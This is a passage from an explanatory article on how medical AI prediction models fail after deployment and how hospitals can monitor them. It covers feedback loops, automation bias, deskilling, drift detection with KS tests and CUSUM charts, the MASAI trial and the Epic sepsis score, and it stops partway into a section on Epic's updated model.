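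The actual false positive rate rose anyway, and a simplified version of the simulation shows why. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with normal treatment, and the model flags 180 of those 900 (20%). If clinicians trust every prediction, those 180 die, and the records show 720 survivors, none of whom the model had flagged. To bring the measured rate back to 20%, the developer lowers the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. For the next patients, the actual rate is (180 + 144) / 900 = 36%. After another round it is 49%.

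None of this changes how the model ranks patients. In the simulation, the AUROC of a logistic regression model stayed stable while its false positive rate kept rising.

Adam and colleagues also compared ways of updating. A model retrained every year did much better than one left unchanged since 1997 when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was one. Retraining on the past year's data alone was among the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new record system. Recent data are more relevant after a change in software, but they also contain the highest share of labels that the model has influenced.

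Clinicians' scepticism slowed the damage. In the simplified example, if clinicians trust only half of the wrong predictions, the rate after one round is 28% instead of 36%. The best repair was to retrain without any of the patients the model had flagged. This worked almost as well as removing exactly the corrupted labels, which is possible only in a simulation, where the researchers know which labels they changed.

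The researchers call their study a worst-case analysis. They assumed that a patient dies whenever a clinician trusts a wrong prediction about them, but few real predictions affect a patient's outcome that much.

### Breaking the loop

A hospital can start by recording what clinicians did because of the model, such as whether they saw an alert and what treatment followed. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that if clinicians usually follow a model's advice, a fall in its measured accuracy may be a sign of success. But comparing patients whose alerts led to treatment with those whose alerts did not can mislead, because clinicians may ignore alerts for patients who look well and would have done better anyway.

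Developers can also include treatment in the model. A model of this kind, which statisticians call prediction under intervention, estimates

P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(T = t))

for each treatment t. For the high-risk group in the alert example, it would give a risk of 30% without the treatment and 15% with it. Both numbers stay correct however many patients clinicians treat, so success no longer looks like error. Balcarcel and colleagues say that these models work best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, developers have to assume that the data include every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others. The asthma patients with pneumonia show how hard it is to estimate the risk without treatment when nearly everyone gets treated.

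Successful alerts create the same difficulty. If clinicians treat every patient who triggers an alert, the hospital stops collecting data on untreated patients at high risk. One solution is to withhold the model's output for a random share of patients. The two groups then otherwise differ only by chance, so comparing them shows the effect of using the model.

The ethical objection is that some patients lose a warning that might have protected them. If the hospital withholds alerts for 10% of the 500 high-risk patients, about 15 of those 50 will deteriorate, instead of seven or eight. The resulting estimate will also be imprecise, since a rate of 30% among 50 patients has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Withholding more alerts would give a precise estimate sooner but put more patients at risk.

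The objection is strongest when good evidence already shows that the alert helps. Until then, nobody knows which group is better off, because the alert might cause overtreatment or distract staff. A related proposal is to build some randomness into the model's decisions, but Adam and colleagues object that clinicians might stop trusting a model that treats two similar patients differently.

A cluster-randomised trial gives the model to some wards, hospitals or clinicians at random and not to others, which avoids treating similar patients on the same ward differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend such trials. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weaker, because other things may have changed at the same time. But trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

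### Automation bias and alert fatigue

All these examples depend on how clinicians respond to a model. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. A radiologist might report a cancer because the software marked a harmless spot, or overlook a real one because the software marked nothing. This can get worse when a system has usually been right, because people then check it less carefully.

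Researchers test for automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several such studies. In experiments, doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In a separate trial, wrong advice misled even doctors trained to use AI. Sánchez treats these findings as preliminary because they come from single studies or designs with important limits. Participants also know that their mistakes won't harm patients, which could make them less careful than usual.

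Alert fatigue is the opposite reaction, in which clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them, including the correct ones. At a prevalence of 1%, the test described earlier raised 108 alerts, nine of them correct. If staff have time for one alert in three and choose at random, they will reach on average only three of the ten sick patients, which reduces the effective sensitivity from 90% to 30%.

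An effective alert can add to alert fatigue. In the alert example, clinicians act on 500 alerts, and only 75 are followed by deterioration. Staff may see the other 425 as false alarms, although treatment prevented deterioration in 75 of those cases. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, notes that automation bias and alert fatigue can both change a model's future inputs and outcomes, creating further feedback loops.

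### Does AI make colonoscopists less skilled?

Deskilling is the loss of an ability that people no longer practise because a machine does the work. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with the software and 40.4% without it.

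A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after clinics introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of them before and 22.4% after, according to Sánchez, though *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives the later figure as 22.1%. The drop could mean that doctors had come to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it.

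But the study was observational and compared two periods. If the later patients were younger or had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the clinicians had lost no skill. Sánchez describes the result as a signal that needs testing, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also urges caution.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of the 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

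| Doctors | Before | With AI | After AI was removed | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards. The drop in Poland corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside both confidence intervals. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a loss of that size, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

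The two studies measured different things. The Norwegian one counted only growths of 5 mm or larger, so its results would not show a decline in finding smaller ones, which are easy to miss. The inexperienced doctors, as a group, were still gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Most of the 13 doctors used the software for only about 100 examinations, whereas a doctor in routine practice might use it for years.

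Learning with AI could even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with the software got better results in examinations they later performed, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore mixed, and little can be inferred from it about other kinds of work, such as reading X-rays or diagnosing from a patient's history.

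### Can a human reviewer make a faulty model safe?

Developers and hospitals often answer concerns about a model's errors by saying that a clinician makes the final decision. Whether this protects patients depends on two rates:

errors after review = (wrong answers the clinician accepts) + (right answers the clinician overturns).

Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A clinician who corrects 80 of those errors but wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 right answers leaves 20 + 45 = 65 errors. A clinician with stronger automation bias, who corrects only 40 errors and overturns the same number of right answers, leaves 60 + 45 = 105, slightly more than the model made alone.

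Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access must have rejected or failed to use many good answers. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a health-cost algorithm, doctors could overrule the algorithm's selections but corrected little of its racial bias.

Clinicians and software can also work well together. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read them in the standard way. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. This is good evidence that people can use a good model safely, but the trial did not test whether they could compensate for a model's poor performance.

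Some faults are hard for any reviewer to see. A doctor may well object to a model in which asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, but has little chance of noticing a predicted risk of 10% when the true risk is 20%. Among 20 such patients, about four will have the disease instead of the expected two, a difference that could easily be chance. Self-fulfilling predictions are even harder to detect. If a model advises against ECMO and the patient dies without it, the death seems to confirm the prediction.

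Reviewers do better if they have information the model lacks, such as how the patient looks, and enough time to use it. Sánchez suggests that clinicians form their own opinion before they see the output, then investigate any disagreement. That should reduce automation bias, but this is a hypothesis, and the extra step takes up some of the time the software was meant to save. Deskilling, if it occurs, would also make clinicians' review a weaker safeguard over the years, because they would become less able to work without the model.

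A hospital can test whether its reviewers catch the model's mistakes. It could give them archived cases, some with known errors in the model's output and some without, and count how many errors they correct and how many right answers they overturn. The test should include the kinds of cases the model is known to get wrong, such as subtle fractures, because reviewers may miss them too.

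## Monitoring and repairing a model in use

A hospital can check a model's inputs within minutes, but it may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was right. This wait, called the label delay, limits how soon anyone can measure the model's accuracy. Staff who want an earlier warning have to watch signals that are only indirectly related to accuracy.

### Five signals, from fastest to slowest

| Signal | When staff can see it | A fault it can reveal | A fault it misses |
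|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | At once | Laboratory results stop reaching the model | A value that arrives on time but is wrong |
| Distribution of inputs | After enough patients, often days | New scanner software changes the images | A new treatment that changes only outcomes |
| Distribution of outputs | After enough patients, often days | Alerts double in a week | The same new treatment |
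| Clinicians' overrides | When clinicians respond, if the software records it | One ward dismisses nearly every alert | Errors that clinicians also make |
| True outcomes | Days to months | Predicted risks are too high | Errors in patients whom nobody tested |

Outdated inputs can do harm even when no field is empty. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) examined BEACON, a model that warns intensive care doctors in Bern of circulatory and respiratory failure. One of its inputs is the latest lactate result. In the eight hours before a circulatory failure, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The low score could reassure a doctor, even though it partly reflected the lack of a recent test. Some patients without a recent test may have looked healthier, but all of them were within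 eight hours of circulatory failure.

BEACON's developers tested for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect, but their test left out the time points with missing lactate or blood pressure measurements, where the problem occurs. Checking the age of each input would flag such cases immediately.

Changes in a model's inputs often show up in its outputs too. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medical device regulator. It describes a breast-screening model that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the model itself had not changed. Staff could have found the fault by comparing the images or simply by counting the recalls.

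A high override rate is a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't show that the model's alerts are wrong. At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues logged the use of a model that predicts the course of tetanus from wearable sensor data. Clinicians were more likely to ignore its alerts in patients with the most severe disease, possibly because they already knew how ill those patients were. In one patient, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts that came within six hours of a change to severe disease.

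### Comparing recent patients with earlier ones

A two-sample comparison tests whether recent data could plausibly come from the same distribution as older data. Guan and colleagues review many versions. One of the simplest, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, works on one numerical input at a time:

1. Choose a reference set, such as the patients used for validation, and a recent set, such as last week's patients.
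2. For every value x of the input, calculate the share of patients at or below x in each set. Call these shares F_ref(x) and F_new(x).
3. Find the largest gap, D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|.
4. Raise an alarm if D is above 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)), where n and m are the numbers of patients in the two sets. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces a gap this large about 5% of the time.

With 500 patients in each set, the limit is 0.086. If 40% of the reference patients and 52% of recent patients have a systolic blood pressure of 120 or less, D is at least 0.12 and the alarm goes off.

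The limit shrinks as the sets grow. With 50,000 patients in each set, it is 0.0086, so a harmless difference of one percentage point would trigger an alarm. Hospitals with a lot of data therefore also need to set a minimum difference worth investigating.

Testing many inputs creates more false alarms. A hospital that tests 40 inputs every week at the 5% level will get an average of two false alarms a week when nothing has changed. Using a stricter level of 0.125% for each test would cut this to about one every 20 weeks. But the limit for 500 patients would then rise to about 0.121, so the test would miss the change in the blood pressure example if its largest gap is exactly 0.12.

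Testing inputs separately also misses changes in how they combine. Patients' ages and weights might each be distributed as before, even though the heaviest patients are now the oldest instead of the youngest. To detect such changes, developers can train a classifier to tell recent patients from reference patients. If its AUROC on patients it has not seen is no higher than 0.5, it has not detected a difference. Guan and colleagues describe a study of an AI system for diabetic retinopathy in which this method detected shifts better than traditional tests but needed more data.

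Staff can also run all these tests on the model's outputs. The tests don't measure whether the model has become less accurate, and they can't detect a pure concept shift.

### A control chart for calibration

Once outcomes arrive, staff can compare them with the predictions. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which factories have long used for quality control, adds up small errors until the total is too large to blame on chance. To detect a model that overestimates risk, add up the week's predicted risks to get the expected number of events, E, and count the events that occurred, O. Then update the running total:

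S_new = max(0, S_old + (E − O) / s − k).

Here s = √(Σ p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation expected by chance if the predicted risks p are correct. The allowance k, often 0.5, keeps ordinary variation from building up. Staff investigate when S exceeds a chosen alarm level. A similar chart with O − E detects underestimated risks.

For example, a hospital has 400 patients a week, each with a predicted risk of 10%, so E = 40 and s = 6. The true risk has fallen to 8.5%, so about 34 patients a week now deteriorate.

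| Week | Events | (E − O) / s | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 31 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 34 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 28 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 31 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 34 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 31 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

No week is more than two standard deviations from the expected number, so a manager who looked at each week separately would probably see nothing wrong. With an alarm level of 4, the chart raises an alarm in week 8.

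A lower alarm level gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. The table uses a standard approximation for this example.

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm, if nothing has changed | Average time to detect the slip to 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 weeks | 4.4 weeks |
| 3 | 2.3 years | 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | 6.5 years | 8.3 weeks |
| 5 | 18 years | 10.3 weeks |

For a single model, a false alarm every 39 weeks may be tolerable. A hospital with 20 such models would get one about every two weeks, and its staff might stop investigating. Raising the alarm level to 4 would reduce this to one about every 17 weeks but delay detection of a real slip by four weeks. Label delay adds to detection time. If doctors take eight weeks to confirm a diagnosis, the average detection time at level 4 is about 16 weeks.

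Rotalinti and colleagues suggest deciding in advance on a warning level that prompts an investigation and an action level that requires a response. Both levels should depend on how much harm an error can do. A triage tool that misses a few more emergencies needs a quicker response than a screening tool that recalls a few more healthy people.

Small groups make false alarms more likely. In Bern, Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to track the difference in BEACON's AUROC between men and women over 18-day periods. The chart briefly rose to 0.231, above its warning limit of 0.225, then fell back. They think small numbers probably caused the spike. The study included only 64 women over 114 days, or about ten per period. But BEACON's overall AUROC for predicting circulatory failure was lower for women (0.81) than for men (0.87), so a hospital should not dismiss the difference just because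 one alarm was probably false.

### Four systems that nobody changed

The best evidence on which signals matter comes from Kopanitsa, who followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time. The table gives each measure at validation, in the first six months of use, and later.

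| System | Label delay | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on hospital wards | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
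| D: 30-day risk from CT and MRI scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In its first six months of use, System A's AUROC fell by only 0.01, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, which means the gap between its high and low predicted risks had become too wide. Staff who monitored only the AUROC would have had little reason to act. System B followed the same pattern.

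System D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 in total, while its calibration slope in the first six months was still statistically compatible with 1. A hospital that tracked only the slope might have found this problem late, so hospitals need to track both measures.

Kopanitsa then tested which signals correlated with the calibration slope. A coefficient of −0.42 means that when the signal was one standard deviation higher, the slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower.

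| Signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Alert responses and overrides | −0.07 | −0.06 | no data | no data |

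Missing inputs were far more closely associated with the decline than demographics were, and the coefficients for demographics and overrides were not statistically distinguishable from zero. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending at the time of the prediction, and notes that staff had not yet completed. A hospital can count these missing inputs without waiting for patient outcomes.

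But these are associations, and they come from one author, one organisation and four systems. The systems are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what else changed on those wards. The figures are monthly, so each system supplies at most about two dozen data points. Missing data and miscalibration both grew over time, and any two quantities that grow over time will correlate. Kopanitsa's analysis of all four systems together adjusted for time and still favoured missing and late data. But a busy ward could cause both late notes and different outcomes, and then repairing the data feed would not restore calibration. The changes in the data came before the decline in some analyses and alongside it in others. Kopanitsa does not report how often an alarm based on missing inputs would have been false.

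Treatment prompted by the models could also have made Systems A and B appear to overestimate risk. Kopanitsa acknowledges this effect but did not model it. The outcome rates suggest that it was not the main cause. System A's reported rate was between 8.7% and 9.1%, so if that range covers the whole study, deterioration did not fall much. A negative intercept with a stable outcome rate would mean that the average prediction had risen to about 11% or 12%, which staff could have seen from the outputs alone.

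The study also excluded systems whose owners had retrained them or changed their thresholds. It therefore shows what can happen to models that nobody maintains, not how often models in general decline.

### Finding the cause and choosing a repair

An alarm shows that something has changed but not what to do about it. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend checking whether performance has really dropped, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether staff now define or record the diagnosis differently. These checks help narrow down the cause, but several changes often happen together, and nobody has a reliable way to work out how much each contributed.

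| Repair | Fault it can mend | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the data feed | Missing, late or wrongly coded inputs | Does not help if medical practice has changed |
| Changing the threshold | Too many or too few alerts | Leaves the predicted risks wrong |
| Recalibrating | Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | Does not improve the ranking of patients |
| Retraining | New links between inputs and outcomes | Can learn faults in the new labels |
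| Rolling back | A harmful update to the model | Does not help if the hospital has changed |
| Withdrawing | A dangerous fault, or one that nobody understands | Patients lose whatever benefit the model gave |

Rotalinti and colleagues report that changing the threshold was enough to repair the breast-screening model, but each version of the mammography software needed its own threshold. In Bern, BEACON raised 16.5% of its alarms in the first hour after admission, about as often for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending these early alarms to doctors. Doctors now get no alert if a patient gets worse in that hour, but they are usually paying close attention then.

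Recalibration fits the calibration line to recent outcomes, then replaces each prediction with the risk the line gives for it. It needs far less data than retraining because it estimates only two numbers, the line's slope and intercept. It could bring System A's slope back to 1 but would leave its AUROC at 0.78. It would help System D even less, because that system's main loss was in ranking.

An update that improves a model's average performance can harm a subgroup. Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions at Mount Sinai in New York from an Epic Systems model that estimates patients' risk of missing an appointment. The model overestimated the risk by 5 to 13 percentage points at most times of day. It underestimated the risk for evening appointments, predicting that 31.7% of patients would miss them when 58.5% did.

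Suppose the hospital recalibrated the model by multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor, lowering a predicted risk of 29% to 19%. Most predictions would improve, but the average prediction for evening appointments would drop to about 21%, even further from 58.5%. Overall calibration would still look much better because evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions. The hospital could recalibrate evening appointments separately, but only if someone had first checked them separately. The mix of services also differed, with women's health making up 42.2% of evening appointments, compared with 5.9% at other times.

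Retraining can also harm subgroups through catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network gets worse at older cases as it adjusts to new ones. Guan and colleagues warn that this can affect rare conditions and particular groups of patients. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old cases into the new training data or by freezing part of the network. They should also run the old and new versions on the same patients. If the new version corrects 60 errors and makes 40 new ones, its accuracy has improved, but someone needs to check which patients the new errors affect.

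Rolling back requires a copy of the old version, and a hospital that uses a supplier's language model may not have one. The hospital can at least watch for changes by regularly asking the model the same test questions. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4, now superseded, changed its answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. Some of those changes may have been random, so a hospital should also repeat the questions on the same day for comparison. In San Diego, a language model extracted sepsis data from patients' records, and its repeated answers matched 95.4% of the time, but only 86.4% of the time when it had to identify an infection from free-text notes.

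Rotalinti and colleagues suggest suspending a diagnostic or triage system while someone investigates a sudden, large decline in its performance. A slow, small decline in a screening tool's performance can usually wait for planned recalibration. Suspension works only if the ward can do the task without the model, so the hospital needs a fallback before anything goes wrong.

### Who does the monitoring?

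For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the United States, including clinicians, computer scientists and specialists in law and ethics. Nearly all knew that models get worse, yet Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured monitoring programme, even at large academic centres that build their own models. The “responsibility vacuum” they describe is that many people were involved in each model, but nobody clearly had the job of maintaining it.

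One informatics chief said that five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that their institution had begun by checking each model once a year. Another person described a laboratory system, not itself an AI model, that produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. A medical AI model that used those results would have received wrong inputs the whole time.

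Owens and colleagues blame incentives more than ignorance. Interviewees told them that institutions feared being left behind, so new tools got money and attention and maintenance did not. They also argue that a hospital may prefer not to monitor its models, since it may escape liability for harm it did not know about. The interviews support the fear of being left behind more directly than they support deliberate avoidance. The study interviewed 21 people, recruited partly through personal contacts, so it cannot show what share of hospitals monitor their models.

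Monitoring is difficult partly because no single organisation has all the relevant information. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, emerging regulatory guidance gives the manufacturer primary responsibility for monitoring and managing drift. The manufacturer knows how the model works and can retrain it, but may not know that nurses on one ward now complete their notes later in the day. Kopanitsa argues that the manufacturer should share responsibility with the hospital's clinical, computing and quality departments. The four-system study supports this, because the signals most closely linked to the decline came from the hospital's data and working practices.

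A shared record of what each model did would help both sides. Noori and colleagues propose one called MedLog, modelled on computer systems' logs of important events. Each record covers one use of a model and has nine fields: identifying details (such as the time), the model version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, any intermediate steps, the output, the outcome, and feedback from users. Software writes the first part when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model then fails. It can add the outcome weeks later under the same identifier, which matches delayed labels to the right predictions.

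In the MedLog pilots, specialists looking for faults found BEACON's problem with old lactate results and the errors for evening appointments. A hospital that keeps a log without assigning anyone to study it may find nothing. The records also contain sensitive information about patients and clinicians and take up storage space. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping only a sample of the detailed records in routine use. That saves space but leaves few records of small groups. A random 1% sample would have kept only about 21 of the 2,122 evening predictions.

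Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody has programmed a computer to look for. In August 2026, ECRI (2026) added errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI to its long-running system for reporting problems with medical devices. Clinicians and hospitals can report confidentially and for free. ECRI investigates and tells the person who reported the problem what it found. If it identifies a wider danger, it issues a public warning or alerts the manufacturer.

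ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey counted people who had noticed errors, so it can't show how often models fail or how many hospitals monitor them. The 35% who were unsure fit what Owens and colleagues heard in their interviews.

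Voluntary reports will miss many failures. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites US government data suggesting that about half of patient safety events go unreported. Gradual drift is probably even less likely to be reported. A doctor may notice and report an invented drug allergy in a draft note, but cannot tell from any single patient's case that a model overestimates risk by a third. Detecting that error requires a log, recorded outcomes and a control chart.

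In November 2026, ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI*, 2026). ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop a method for evaluating these devices after deployment. It also urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

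## How clinical validation of a product differs from research on failure

A hospital that monitors a model learns how one product performs on its own wards. Clinical validation also concerns a single product, while most of the research described so far concerns whole classes of models. The table compares validation with this research on five points.

| | Clinical validation | Research on failure |
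|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this product work well enough for its intended use? | Why do models of this kind go wrong, and when? |
| Unit studied | One version of a product, with its users and setting | A class of models, such as chest X-ray classifiers |
| Evidence | Accuracy studies, external validation, randomised trials | Experiments that change one condition, simulations, analysis of errors |
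| Time covered | The study period, and afterwards only while the product and its setting stay similar | As long as developers build models the same way, though measured error rates go out of date |
| Who acts on the result | Regulators, hospital buyers, clinicians | Developers, testers, people who write standards |

A validation result can become outdated when the manufacturer retrains the model, or even when the model hasn't changed, as with the four systems that Kopanitsa followed.

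Findings about a class of models tend to last longer than the validation results of one product, but they are a poor guide to how any single product performs. If a laboratory's software uses a pathology foundation model whose output strongly reflects which hospital a slide came from, the laboratory has good reason to test the software on slides from other hospitals. But it can't tell from this how many diagnoses the software gets wrong.

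### Accuracy studies, external validation and randomised trials

Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures on X-rays. In an accuracy study, researchers run it on patients' X-rays and compare its answers with a reference diagnosis. External validation is an accuracy study at a new hospital. Both can show how often the software is right in the patients tested, but not whether patients do better when doctors use it.

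Suppose that, of 1,000 patients with a fracture, doctors working alone miss 80 and the software alone misses 50. If the software's 50 misses are all among the doctors' 80, it can point out only 30 of the fractures the doctors missed. If the two sets of misses don't overlap, it can point out all 80. The software's sensitivity is 95% in both cases. The benefit also depends on whether the doctors believe the software and whether the extra fractures need treatment.

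A randomised trial can measure the combined effect because patients or wards with the software otherwise differ only by chance from those without it.

A trial usually gives little information about why it got its result. If patients do no better with the software, it may be inaccurate, or doctors may have ignored it. A trial large enough to measure the average effect may also include too few patients with a rare kind of fracture to show that the software misses it.

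### The MASAI mammography trial

In the MASAI trial, Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. Researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI. Lund University explains that the software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), the software reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

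Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever harm them. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

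| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI met the non-inferiority criterion. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

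Sensitivity did improve significantly. For a screening programme, it is calculated as

sensitivity = screen-detected / (screen-detected + interval).

With the 6.4 and 5.0 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women mentioned earlier, this gives a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and about 74% without it. However, AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Most of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening or might never have caused symptoms, and these results can't show which.

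The claim in ICT&Health's headline is also stronger than the evidence supports. Gommers and colleagues report 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without it, but they don't present the difference as a tested effect.

Even so, this is some of the best evidence for any medical AI product. The trial was large, working radiologists used the software on real patients, and more detection alone could not improve the main outcome. The trial supports using AI this way in a programme like Sweden's, where monitoring would still be needed. It doesn't cover other software, or countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

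### The Epic sepsis score

Researchers have done both kinds of research on the sepsis score made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three US health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It scored each inpatient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

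*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used proprietary model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the developer's figure. HealthDay (2021) reports that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Since about 7% of stays involved sepsis, about one in eight flagged patients had it. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, so it could have improved care for at most 7% of patients with sepsis.

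Part of the gap between these results and Epic's came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, though Epic's analysis was not wrong. Results also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the score performed worse at those where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

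These studies measured how well the product worked. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, investigated why it sometimes seemed to work. They suspected the kind of leakage described earlier, in which a model picks up from doctors' orders that they already suspect the disease. Of 3,766 hospital stays with sepsis, 85% included an order for antibiotics, fluids or relevant blood tests before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

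The researchers calculated the score's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, Epic's score was no better than guessing. But leaving out later predictions also removes information that any model would need, so for comparison Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's score fell by 0.15. Signs of doctors' suspicion in the data therefore probably explain some of the score's drop, but not all of it.

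An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. That is possible, because we can't tell from one hospital's results how the score performs elsewhere.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis prediction model, which a hospital can retrain on its own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems that had each retrained it.

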